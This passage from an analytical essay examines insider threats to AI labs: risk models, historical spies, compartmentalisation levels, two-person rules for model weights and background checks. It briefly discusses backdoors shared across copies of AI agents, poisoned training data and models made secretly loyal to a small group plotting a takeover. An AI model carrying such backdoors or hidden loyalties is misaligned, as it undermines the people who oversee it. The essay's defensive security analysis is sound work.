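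It isn't always clear who should be counted as having access. Anthropic's security policy defines a "sophisticated" insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. In the debate around *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critic argued that "insiders" naturally means people who work at Anthropic. That reading excludes Amazon and Google employees who can reach the machines that run the weights. If they count, there could be many more people with access than the lab's own records suggest.

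People removed from an access list may also find ways to keep their access. Don Norman, who studies how people use technology, warned in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that the most dedicated workers will defeat any rule that stops them from working. They prop locked doors open with waste baskets and write down passwords they can't remember. An engineer who loses access may ask a colleague to run the job, or borrow the colleague's login. The lab then has as many people with access as before, but is less sure who they are.

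People off the list can also be a threat, as the allegations about the OpenAI recorder suggest. Suppose that insiders who try to steal the secret succeed half the time if they are on the list, and once in a hundred attempts if they are off it. In the company of 5,000 with a list of 50, the people on the list would create a 2.5% yearly risk of theft, and the people off it would create a risk of nearly 5% because there are so many more of them. The success rates are invented, but any lab where ordinary staff can get close to its secrets has this problem. Total headcount still matters, though less than the length of the list.

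### When staff differ, and when they turn together

An adversary will try hardest to turn the people who know the most, and those are the people a lab most needs to keep on the list. The formula leaves this out, because it gives everyone the same chance of turning. Suppose that on a list of 500, 50 core researchers each have a 0.5% yearly chance of turning and the other 450 each have a 0.05% chance. The total risk is 38%, much as before. Removing the 450 lowers it only to 22%, not to the 5% that the simple formula gives for a group of 50.

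The assumption that people turn independently is also doubtful. A scandal or a round of dismissals can embitter many employees at once, and an "ambitious leader" may draw in colleagues. Suppose that p is 0.01% in nine years out of ten and 0.91% in the tenth, so that it still averages 0.1%. For 500 people, the chance of at least one insider in a year chosen at random falls from 39% to 14%, but the average number of insiders stays the same. Most of them now appear in the bad year, which has four or five on average. A rule that two people must approve a sensitive action is most likely to fail in that year.

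A shorter access list doesn't necessarily make recruitment by an intelligence service less likely, because recruiters pick their targets. If a service can make ten approaches a year and each has a 2% chance of success, it has an 18% chance of recruiting someone, whether the list has 50 names or 500. This example doesn't entirely support Nevo's case for limiting the list, which is that recruiting is "a numbers game" in which no organisation can get to every person.

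The number of people with access matters again if the recruiter can tell who is vulnerable. Suppose one person in 50 is open to blackmail, and one in five of those would agree when approached. If 500 people have access, about ten are vulnerable, so the service can direct all ten of its approaches at them and has an 89% chance of recruiting at least one. If 50 people have access, only about one is vulnerable. The other nine approaches have to go to ordinary employees, and the chance drops to 33%.

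This assumes that the recruiter can find the vulnerable people, which is harder in a large group. A foreign service could study the lives of 20 people in depth, but probably not of 2,000. Each person on a short list also tends to hold more access, so recruiting one justifies a larger bribe. These effects raise p as n falls. If a lab cuts its list from 500 to 50 and the remaining people become ten times as likely to turn, it has gained nothing. A tenfold rise seems extreme, so shorter lists probably help, though by less than the formula suggests. A lab can keep more of the benefit by not revealing who is on the list.

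### How long can a group keep a secret?

The nearest thing to a measured value of p comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked whether thousands of people could have faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer without anyone talking. His model assumes that each of N people has a small yearly chance p of giving the secret away, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. The rate at which the secret fails at time t is then

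φ(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^N(t)

This is the basic formula again, except that the size of the group can change over time. The chance L that the secret is out by time t is

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

where the integral adds up the failure rate from the beginning until t. If the group stays the same size, the integral is simply φ multiplied by t.

The original article used that simple product in every case, which is wrong for a group that shrinks. It implied that the chance of a secret having been exposed could rise and then fall as the people who knew it died, but a secret stays exposed once it is out. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) used the integral instead, so the chance can never fall. His results for groups of constant size did not change.

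To estimate p, Grimes used three real secrets that insiders had exposed. The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic methods. For each one, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least a half by the time the secret came out, and calculated p from that.

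| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest plausible p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

At the lowest of these rates, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. The limit is about 1,250 people for ten years and 251 for fifty years. At the FBI rate, the five-year limit falls to 42 people. For a lab in which 500 people know a secret, the yearly risk of exposure ranges from 0.2% to 11.5%, which is too wide a range to be much help in deciding how many people should know something.

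The inputs are also shaky. Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, although far fewer people knew about PRISM. If only 300 did, the estimate of p would be a hundred times higher. He deliberately chose large headcounts to favour the conspirators. For the FBI, he counted the years from 1992, when an employee began writing to superiors about the bad science. Counting from 1932, when the laboratory opened, would lower the estimate more than tenfold. He also acknowledged that using only exposed secrets might make p look too high, because nobody can study the secrets that were kept. He thought his large headcounts more than made up for this, but three cases are too few to show whether they did.

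Because φ can never exceed 1, the formula also implies that even a group of a million people would take about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes calculates 3.17 years for a supposed cancer conspiracy of 714,000 people, but the figure would be about one year if each person's risk simply added up. This flaw barely affects groups as small as an access list.

The biggest difficulty is that Grimes studied a different kind of betrayal, in which Snowden and the others told the public about conduct they considered wrong. A lab that behaves well gives its staff less reason to do that, but its secrets are worth a lot of money to a competitor, whereas the government's mistreatment of syphilis patients had no such commercial value. The rate for labs could therefore be higher or lower than Grimes's figures, and a lab might never find out which, because thieves have strong reasons to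 keep quiet.

### More guards, more possible traitors

Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make a nuclear site less secure, partly because any new guard might be working with terrorists. He was objecting to experts who had urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bodyguards have attacked the person they were protecting before. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards shot her while she was India's prime minister.

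*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) retells Sagan's comparison of guards to aircraft engines. Each extra engine makes a total loss of power less likely, but it might also catch fire and destroy the plane. Beyond some number, the added risk of fire outweighs the added protection against losing power.

His two other reasons were that people make less effort when they think someone else is checking, and that an organisation that feels safer takes more risks. To illustrate the loss of effort, he supposed that a single guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards then do slightly better than one, but with six, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero.

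Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied that this result depended on the arithmetic. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) assumes that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, instead of by 15 percentage points. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly as more are added. If the reduction is 5%, effectiveness rises to almost 100% and stays there. No public data showed which assumption was right, and Bunn suggested testing them with the mock attacks that nuclear sites already run.

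Bunn also argued that a larger force can cope better with a traitor. It has enough people to enforce a two-person rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards used a three-person rule. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the fight becomes four against four. With 20 guards, it becomes 19 against four. But he agreed with Sagan that growth can be dangerous, especially when a site hires in a hurry and does less thorough background checks.

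Others were less convinced by Sagan's argument. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considered redundancy "of little relevance" to nuclear security. Unlike a spare engine, one guard can't necessarily do the whole job alone. Yellman, a later critic, thought Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan tested the idea in a computer simulation, in which security improved at first as the site hired guards, but began to decline before it reached the target. That decline follows largely from the assumption that the site's ability to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, which makes infiltration easier. Still, the result suggests that a fast-growing lab should expand its security team's capacity to supervise people before it expands anything else.

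Bunn's point about outnumbering the traitor applies to only some threats to a lab. Extra honest people help if an engineer slips poisoned examples into a model's training data, because a second or third reviewer may catch them. But if one of twenty researchers memorises a training method and tells a rival about it, the other nineteen can't undo the leak by being loyal. Sagan's warning therefore applies most directly to secrets that one person can carry away.

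This applies to the defenders too. RAND's programme for SL3 calls for staff to review sensitive activity by hand, and for an elite outside team that tries to break in with access to the system's design and code. Those measures are sensible, but everyone who carries them out is another person the lab has to trust. How much these people help depends on whether they report their suspicions. Nevo says that this matters a great deal, and that when an insider turns, some of the people around them usually suspect it. Sagan's point about effort suggests that in a large team, each of them may assume that somebody else has already reported it.

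In a panel discussion transcribed by Stanford's international security centre (CISAC, 2017), Sagan recalled that he and Bunn had started working together because their exchange showed them how little good evidence existed. Their paper, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, reports that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. This finding can't be used to estimate p, because it doesn't include the many people who had access and stole nothing.

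### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is a good historical test of whether the number of staff or the positions they hold matter more to insider risk. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and perhaps half a million worked on it at some point. Most of them didn't know what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women separated uranium for the bomb by keeping the needles on their control panels within a set range. Many learned the purpose of their work only when the news of Hiroshima broke.

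The basic formula makes an insider practically certain in a workforce of 125,000. If 0.1% of people became insiders each year, there would be 125 a year. But an operator at Oak Ridge who wanted to help the Soviet Union could have revealed very little beyond the position of a needle on a meter.

The Soviet Union obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where a few thousand people worked on the weapon itself. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, had offered his services to Soviet intelligence in 1941 while working on Britain's bomb research. He came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944 and joined the theoretical division. In 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the bomb. Hans Bethe, who ran the division, later called him one of its most valuable members.

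Theodore Hall was much more junior. He arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, aged 18 and just out of Harvard, and worked on experiments for the same bomb. That October, while on leave in New York, he contacted the Soviets himself. He and Fuchs did not know about each other, which made them more useful, because Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949. Fuchs confessed the following year, but the United States never prosecuted Hall.

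Historians have identified two more Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the machinist David Greenglass and the engineer Oscar Seborer. Four spies among a few thousand people is roughly one in a thousand during the war. The same proportion across the whole project would mean several hundred spies, far more than historians have found. Many scientists then sympathised with the Soviet Union, a wartime ally, which probably explains part of the difference. Soviet intelligence also had far more reason to recruit a physicist than a machine operator in Tennessee.

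At least one important spy worked outside Los Alamos. Soviet military intelligence had trained George Koval before the US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge. He checked radiation levels there and could go almost anywhere on the site, so he learned things that the operators around him never did. He had this access even though he was neither senior nor part of the scientific core. Some jobs at a modern lab also come with broad access, such as that of the administrator who maintains everyone's computers.

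A smaller Manhattan Project would not have stopped Fuchs. Dismissing half the workforce at Oak Ridge would not have affected what he knew, and any list of people essential to the bomb's design would have included him. A stricter list at Los Alamos might have excluded a teenager like Hall. The Soviets would then have lost their second source and perhaps some confidence in the first, but they would still have had the design. Similarly, an AI lab that dismissed its salespeople and recruiters would do little to protect its training methods. To protect those methods much better, it would have to keep them from some of the researchers who use them.

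## Can a leading lab stay small, or must it divide its secrets instead?

The leading labs have shown no sign of staying small. Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023, according to the technology news site The Information. Its reporter Palazzolo put the number at around 3,000 in May 2026, about ten times the figure at the end of 2023. TrueUp, a site that tracks technology jobs, gives a higher but less reliable estimate of 4,000 people in mid-2026, up 171% in a year.

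OpenAI had 375 people in February 2023 and 770 by the end of that year. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had 4,500 and planned to reach 8,000 by December. The newspaper relied on two people who knew about the plans, and Reuters could not verify the story. Google DeepMind had roughly 6,000 staff in 2025, although Google's accounts give no separate figure. That number leaves out many of the engineers who work on Google's data centres, as Linwei Ding did.

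When a company grows this fast, colleagues barely know one another. If TrueUp's estimate is right, at least 63% of Anthropic's staff in mid-2026 had been there for less than a year. Insiders usually turn against their employer well after joining, so newcomers aren't especially likely to be thieves. But a manager who has known her team for only a few months has little idea how they normally behave, and may miss the changes that Shaw and Sellers treat as warnings. Fast hiring also gives a foreign intelligence service more chances to get its own candidate hired.

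Much of the growth in staff comes from selling AI. OpenAI planned to hire mostly for product development, engineering, research and sales, and also wanted specialists to help businesses use its tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* links much of the hiring to Frontier, a platform that OpenAI builds into its customers' operations, which requires developers to work on site.

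Labs need revenue from these customers to pay for computing power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. A lab that has to earn enough to cover such large commitments needs salespeople, support engineers and lawyers.

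A lab employee who installs software at a bank doesn't need access to the lab's secrets. New researchers are harder to exclude, because many need to know the lab's methods to do their jobs. Labs don't publish how many people have access, so outsiders can't tell whether that number has grown as fast as the total staff.

### Two labs that stayed small

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors still gave it about $3 billion in its first year. In early 2025 it had about 20 employees. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company discouraged them from naming it on LinkedIn, and that job candidates had to leave their phones in a container that blocks radio signals.

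A lab of 20 people is unlikely to contain an insider threat, but each of them probably knows most of what matters. Daniel Gross, one of Safe Superintelligence's three founders, presumably knew its whole research plan when he left for Meta in the summer of 2025, so a competitor gained someone with that knowledge without having to steal anything. The company had not released a model by then, so it was hard to judge whether it had secrets that a larger lab would want.

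DeepSeek is a better test of what a small team can build, and it showed that one can get near the frontier. The Chinese lab had fewer than 200 staff in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. Its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, funded it, so it needed few salespeople. That March, the press reported that High-Flyer was holding some employees' passports to limit their travel. But DeepSeek also published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model, giving away much of what an American lab would try to hide.

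Both labs had backers who didn't need them to sell much. A company that has already promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars can hardly copy those labs.

### Can AI take people off the access list?

AI models now write most of the code at the leading labs, which might let a lab give fewer employees access to its secrets without shrinking the company. If one engineer directing ten AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) can do the work of ten engineers, the other nine no longer need access to the training code.

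This hasn't stopped payrolls from growing, but it may later, since Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning having AI improve AI.

The agents need the access that the nine engineers gave up, because a program can't edit training code without reading it. In some ways they are safer than people. An agent has no debts and no relatives whom a foreign service could threaten, and the lab can record everything it does. But the agents follow instructions from the one remaining engineer, who now controls the access of ten workers and has lost nine colleagues who might have noticed something odd. If the agents are copies of the same model, a trick that works on one will probably work on all ten, and a backdoor in the model will be in every copy.

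AI can also spread secrets between teams. If a lab trains an internal assistant on all its code and documents, an employee may be able to use it to learn about a method they don't have permission to read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include controls on using insights as training data, starting at level 2 of their scale. At level 4, they would ban coding assistants that don't run locally.

Even when AI writes the code, the people who decide what to try next have to understand the methods. So AI probably reduces the number of people who can open the code more than the number who know the methods.

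### Dividing the secrets

A lab that can't stay small can still limit how much each person knows. It can divide its secrets among groups so that each group learns only what its work requires, which security specialists call compartmentalisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle of their scheme for protecting insights, and they show how it works by following one request through every level.

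In their example, an imaginary lab has a training recipe that reaches a given performance with far less computing power than competitors need. The recipe belongs to the team that runs training. Dr Chen, on the data team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency changes with the data mixture, because her team is deciding what to collect next.

With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves a copy on her laptop. At level 1 the lab encrypts and logs its messages, but any employee can still open the training team's files, so a thief needs only one employee's login.

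At level 2 the lab shares sensitive work only with the teams that need it. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. This practice depends on managers' judgement and on people accepting that they won't see everything, because no technical controls enforce it.

At level 3 the lab turns these habits into formal compartments. Each has a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. The training recipe is in ALPINE, while Chen works in SUMMIT. The owner of ALPINE has to authorise the transfer, and a member of ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques. Software blocks anyone who isn't on the list and records what passes between compartments. It raises an alert in Chen's case because nothing has gone from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.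 An insider who tried to collect a little from every compartment would leave a record of repeated requests.

At level 4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so even an administrator with full control of SUMMIT's servers can't read ALPINE's files. This guards against the kind of broad access George Koval had at Oak Ridge. Two people in ALPINE must approve Chen's request. Her copy of the summary has a unique hidden mark so investigators can trace it if it leaks, and the operating system restricts where she can send any document she makes from it. The lab may also plant false information to see where it turns up.

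At level 5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and people who move between them may have to wait out a cooling-off period. Chen doesn't know who works in the ALPINE compartment. She sends her request for a summary through administrators, who can see that the request exists but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary inside their secure building, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then carry it on a storage device to a handover point, because no network connects the buildings. Staff can't work on the insights from home, need approval for some foreign travel and might have to live on site.

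Chen receives much the same summary at level 5 as at level 2. A lab that starts from open chat channels can therefore stop a lot of careless sharing quite cheaply. The later levels cost far more and mainly make it harder for a determined person to get the rest of the recipe.

A lab that divides its secrets also has to decide where to draw the boundaries between them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, for example, separating new architectures from ways of processing data, current capabilities from future plans, and general methods from those specific to dangerous capabilities.

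### How much does dividing them help?

Dividing secrets limits what one insider can take, but it doesn't make staff more loyal. Consider again 500 people who each have a 0.1% chance of turning against the lab in a given year, which makes a 39% chance that at least one does. If they share everything, that person can take all the lab's secrets. If the lab splits its secrets and its researchers into ten compartments of 50 people, the chance that somebody turns is still 39%. But any particular compartment has only a 5% chance of containing an insider, and the chance that all ten do in the same year is practically zero.

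The benefit of dividing secrets depends on whether a thief can use one piece without the others. If reproducing a model takes ten pieces, a thief who has none gains very little from stealing one. But a well-funded competitor that already has good versions of nine may want only the tenth, and a single insider with access to it can supply it.

Compartments also protect less when some people can see into all of them. If five research directors can read everything, there is a 0.5% chance each year that one of them betrays the lab, which is well below 39% but far above the chance of ten separate betrayals. Level 5 removes such people from the top compartments, although someone still has to decide what the lab will build. Whoever hid the recorder at OpenAI put it in an executive conference room, which may be the best place to eavesdrop on a company with good compartments.

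### What labs have done

In 2024, OpenAI began restricting what staff could discuss, a practice it called "information tenting", according to a Financial Times report of July 2025. While the company was developing o1, codenamed Strawberry, people on the project had to check that a colleague was also in the "Strawberry tent" before talking about it in shared parts of the office. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing". OpenAI later let people into some projects without telling them about others. It also kept some technology on computers isolated from other networks, installed fingerprint scanners and blocked unapproved outgoing internet connections.

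These measures span three of RAND's levels. A codename and a membership list resemble level 3, asking staff to check each other's membership relies on the good habits of level 2, and isolated computers appear at level 4. The public reports don't show how many people were in each tent, which matters more than what the company called it.

Other labs have taken similar steps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2023 interview that the company limited how many people knew about each of its main gains in training efficiency. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay before researchers could publish strategically important papers on generative AI. The delay temporarily keeps ideas from competitors, but it doesn't stop those ideas from spreading inside the company.

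### The two-person rule

A model's weights are harder to divide than a set of methods, since one copied file holds the whole model. A lab can instead require two authorised people to approve any copying of the weights. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was using such a rule for access to its weights. Labs can enforce the rule by splitting a decryption key between two people, so that neither can open the file alone.

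Suppose 100 people can approve such an action, and each has a 0.1% yearly chance p of turning. The expected number of insiders is 100 × 0.001, or 0.1. A thief now needs an accomplice, so the number that matters is how many pairs contain two insiders. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if people turn independently, the chance that both members of a pair have turned is p × p. The expected number of such pairs is

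n(n − 1)/2 × p²

For 100 people, this is 4,950 pairs multiplied by one in a million, or about 0.005. The rule reduces the expected number of ways to steal the weights by a factor of twenty.

| People who can approve | Expected insiders per year | Expected pairs of insiders per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 12.5 |

The number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, so a group five times as large has about 25 times as many dangerous pairs. By this measure, the rule works best in a group that is already small and has no benefit at 5,000 people.

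The lab can do better by choosing the second person at random. An insider among the 100 then has a 0.1% chance that the colleague assigned to a request has also turned. If each insider makes one attempt, the expected number of thefts falls from 0.005 a year to 0.0001. An insider could keep cancelling requests until the right partner comes up, but that would look strange in the logs.

These estimates assume that people turn independently, but a thief will try to recruit others. If an insider asks one friend for help and the friend has a 5% chance of agreeing, the expected number of pairs rises by 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005, which is as much as all 4,950 independent pairs contribute. The rule can still expose a plot that it doesn't prevent, because the friend may go to security, as the Tesla employee did when someone offered him $1 million.

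The second person can help an insider without being disloyal. Ding's colleague scanned his badge, and nothing in the public account suggests that the colleague knew about the theft. If people approve three in ten of a trusted teammate's requests without reading them, the expected number of successful insiders is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03, which is six times the figure for independent pairs. Engineers who approve dozens of routine changes a day could easily get into this habit.

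A bad year at the company raises p for everyone at once. Suppose, as before, that p is 0.01% in nine years out of ten and 0.91% in the tenth. The average number of insiders stays at 0.1 a year, but the average number of pairs rises from 0.005 to 0.04, because almost all the pairs appear in the bad year.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include compulsory holidays and job rotation at level 4. They want irregularities to be noticed while the usual person is away, and rotation also separates pairs who have worked together for years. None of these measures protects an idea that an employee can remember, because the employee can tell someone without a colleague's approval.

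### What secrecy costs

Compartments slow research down. Chen could have had her answer in ten minutes on the chat channel, but at level 5 her request might pass through five or more people. She might also ask the wrong question, since she doesn't know what is in the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it will be particularly hard to keep AI researchers in single compartments, because they often need to combine insights from several areas.

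The Manhattan Project had the same difficulty. Richard Feynman, who ran a group at Los Alamos that did calculations on punch-card machines, recalled that its young technicians completed three problems in nine months when they didn't know what the numbers were for. After he got permission to tell them, they completed nine in three months. Feynman was a famous storyteller, and the group had also improved its methods, so one shouldn't attribute the whole increase to openness. He also described a visit to Oak Ridge, where workers were handling uranium solution without knowing that enough of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Similar ignorance could hurt an AI lab, for example if the people testing a model don't know how it was trained.

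RAND's experts broadly agreed about levels 1 and 2. They also generally accepted both the need for security and the considerable harm that stronger measures would do to productivity, collaboration and culture. They disagreed about whether the benefit was worth it for a particular organisation. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

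People can agree on how much compartments slow research and still disagree about whether to use them, as a rough calculation shows. Consider a lab that is six months ahead of its competitors, has 500 researchers who know everything, and would lose its whole lead if any of them stole its secrets. If each researcher has a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, the lab can expect to lose 2.4 months of its lead to theft each year. Ten compartments would reduce this to 0.3 months, saving about two months. If they also slow research by a fifth, the lab loses 2.4 months of progress, which makes them slightly worse than doing nothing. With a lead of a year, the saving doubles and they are clearly worth having. With a six-month lead and a 0.01% yearly chance of theft per researcher, they save only about a week, far less than the progress lost.

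These numbers are invented, and they cover only the lab's lead over its competitors. A stolen method for building a dangerous model could also harm people with no stake in the lab, and the lab has little commercial reason to account for that harm.

### Silos under trustworthy command

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument for secrecy centres on that wider harm. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) sets out what a project would need to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, without catastrophe. Yudkowsky wrote the text in November 2017. MIRI's staff tried several times to revise it, then published it nearly unchanged with reminders of its age.

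Yudkowsky's six requirements are a trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of how hard it is to make AI safe, enough resources to stay ahead, operational security strong enough to stop theft, and "research closure", the ability to keep discoveries inside a trusted group. He graded performance on each one. Closure is "token" when researchers can get away with not publishing, at some personal sacrifice. It improves when some of them form a closed silo with the leaders' approval. It becomes adequate when everyone accepts secrecy and the project silos information that not everyone needs.

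His security standards rise in a similar way. At the token level, strangers can't wander through the building. At the "improving" level, "Your little brother cannot steal the IP" (the project's intellectual property). An adequate project screens every member roughly as a government would for a security clearance and runs its AGI on guarded machines with no outside connection, so that even a major government couldn't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort.

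Yudkowsky thought all this necessary because he expected that, for at least a year, the builders would not be able to make an AGI safe enough to use, but anyone with the code could remove its safeguards and destroy the world. He also guessed that a group with the leaked ideas could build a dangerous version with a tenth of the work. If he was right, preventing a leak would easily justify a few months of slower research. Someone who expects a gradual transition, in which many groups have similar systems and can defend themselves against one another, has much less reason to accept such extreme secrecy.

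He also saw that growth can undo good security. If a project that screens its staff merges with one that only requires confidentiality agreements, the combined project will include unscreened people. A lab that hires thousands of people a year faces a similar problem.

Leading labs now keep more of their research secret than they did in 2017, largely for commercial reasons. This provides part of the closure Yudkowsky argued for, but it doesn't make the people in command trustworthy. He wanted every board member to understand the danger, and to accept that the technical leaders might have a way to erase the disks if the board suddenly tried to release the AI. A small group would then have the power to overrule the people who legally control the company. He was wary of military-grade protection because he doubted that any organisation able to provide it would be trustworthy.

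Anthropic has tried to settle who is in charge through its legal structure, though this can't guarantee that those people will behave well. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that generally elects a majority of the board and whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. A company belonging to the seven founders will have 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support, and the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

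### When the trusted group is the danger

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, raises the opposite worry, that a short access list can be dangerous because the people on it no longer need anyone else's help. In the past, anyone seizing a country needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop the attempt. AI systems could do much of that work instead. A few people with sole access to the best models might use them to plan a takeover, break into computer systems or design weapons. They might also make the models secretly loyal to them, and that loyalty would remain when governments or armies adopted the models.

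A small group has fewer potential thieves, but also fewer people who might report wrongdoing. Suppose each person who can see a forbidden training job has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person does so is over 99% with 50 such people, but only 41% with five. If AI agents do the work and follow orders, there may be no human witnesses. Strict compartments also make reporting less likely, since an engineer who sees only a tenth of a project may not recognise that anything is wrong. Measures against leaks may also discourage staff from speaking out.

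This disagreement is partly about which access a lab restricts. A thief needs the weights or the methods, whereas a witness needs to know what the most capable models can do, who is using them and for what. A lab can let only 20 people copy the weights and still show hundreds a record of the large jobs running on its computers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favour strong information security, together with more openness about capabilities and access for several independent groups. The two-person rule can also provide a witness if it applies to the chief executive and the second approver doesn't report to the first.

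Outsiders can replace some of the missing witnesses. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They are to work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols for talking to employees and resolving disputes. Each assessor is another person who could leak something. OpenAI's leaders agreed to let the assessors in and can ask them to leave, so the assessors may be a weak check if those leaders decide to misuse a model.

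## What does a background check at an AI lab consist of?

In a background check, the employer, or more often a specialist firm it pays, compares what an applicant has claimed with what records and other people can confirm. This gives an AI lab some evidence for deciding whether to trust a researcher, contractor or outside assessor with its secrets.

A background check is part of personnel security, the practice of managing the risk from people inside an organisation. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) divide personnel security measures into three groups. "Pre-trust" measures, such as the background check, come before a person gets access. "In-trust" measures, such as monitoring, continue while they have it. The "foundations", which include governance and culture, support both. Paul Martin used to run the British government's centre for protective security advice. He and Mercer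 write that much of the field's practice rests on custom and has only limited evidence behind it.

### What each step can reveal

A background check starts with identity. The applicant presents a passport or similar document, and someone confirms that it is genuine and belongs to the applicant. The rest of the check depends on this step because every later search uses the applicant's name.

The checker then asks universities and former employers to confirm degrees, job titles and dates. If an applicant lied about any of these, the dishonesty may worry a lab more than the missing qualification. But many employers confirm only a title and dates for fear of a lawsuit, so the checker may never learn that an applicant was dismissed for copying files. An AI researcher's public record of papers, co-authors and funders can also reveal a position that they left off their CV.

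A criminal record search looks for convictions and sometimes for pending charges. Most private employers in the United States can't search the FBI's fingerprint files, so screening firms rely on court records and commercial databases. These sources can easily miss an offence committed in another country. A search on a 25-year-old engineer also covers only a few adult years.

Financial checks usually rely on a credit report, which lists loans, missed payments and bankruptcies. Heavy debts give someone a reason to take a bribe, as they did for Kevin Mallory. But a credit report doesn't show income or savings, so it won't reveal money from a suspicious source. Aldrich Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house while the CIA was paying him less than $70,000 a year. A credit report wouldn't have shown the purchase, because he didn't take out a mortgage.

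Applicants choose references who like them, so a careful investigator asks each reference who else knows the applicant. These conversations can reveal things that no record contains, such as a habit of ignoring rules, which is one of the predispositions in Shaw and Sellers's model of how insiders turn against their employers.

The lab can also look for outside interests, such as second jobs, investments and company directorships. Many countries publish registers of companies and their directors. A search of Chinese registers in 2023 might have found the company that Linwei Ding was setting up while he worked for Google.

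Questions about foreign contacts cover relatives, partners and close friends abroad, as well as travel and foreign income. The answers can show whether a hostile government could put pressure on an applicant through their family. Few records list a person's friends, so this step depends mostly on what the applicant chooses to disclose.

In an interview, an investigator can go through all of this with the applicant and ask about gaps and contradictions. The applicant may also admit to a debt or an affair that a blackmailer could use. If the lab hires them anyway, a threat to tell their employer no longer works.

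Martin and Mercer describe trustworthiness as combining benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. A check provides decent evidence of competence and some evidence of integrity and consistency, because it compares a person's claims with their past. It reveals much less about their intentions. A rigorous employer may add a psychological assessment, but this helps only a little. Martin and Mercer report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) are associated with a "slightly higher" risk of insider behaviour, which is a weak reason to reject anyone.

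### How a stolen identity passes the check

In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, announced that it had mistakenly hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team. It had held four video interviews with the applicant, verified references and run a background check, which found no problems. But the applicant was using an American's stolen identity and a stock photograph altered with AI. The company's laptop began loading malicious software as soon as the new hire received it. KnowBe4's security team cut off the laptop's access within about half an hour, and the company says it lost no data.

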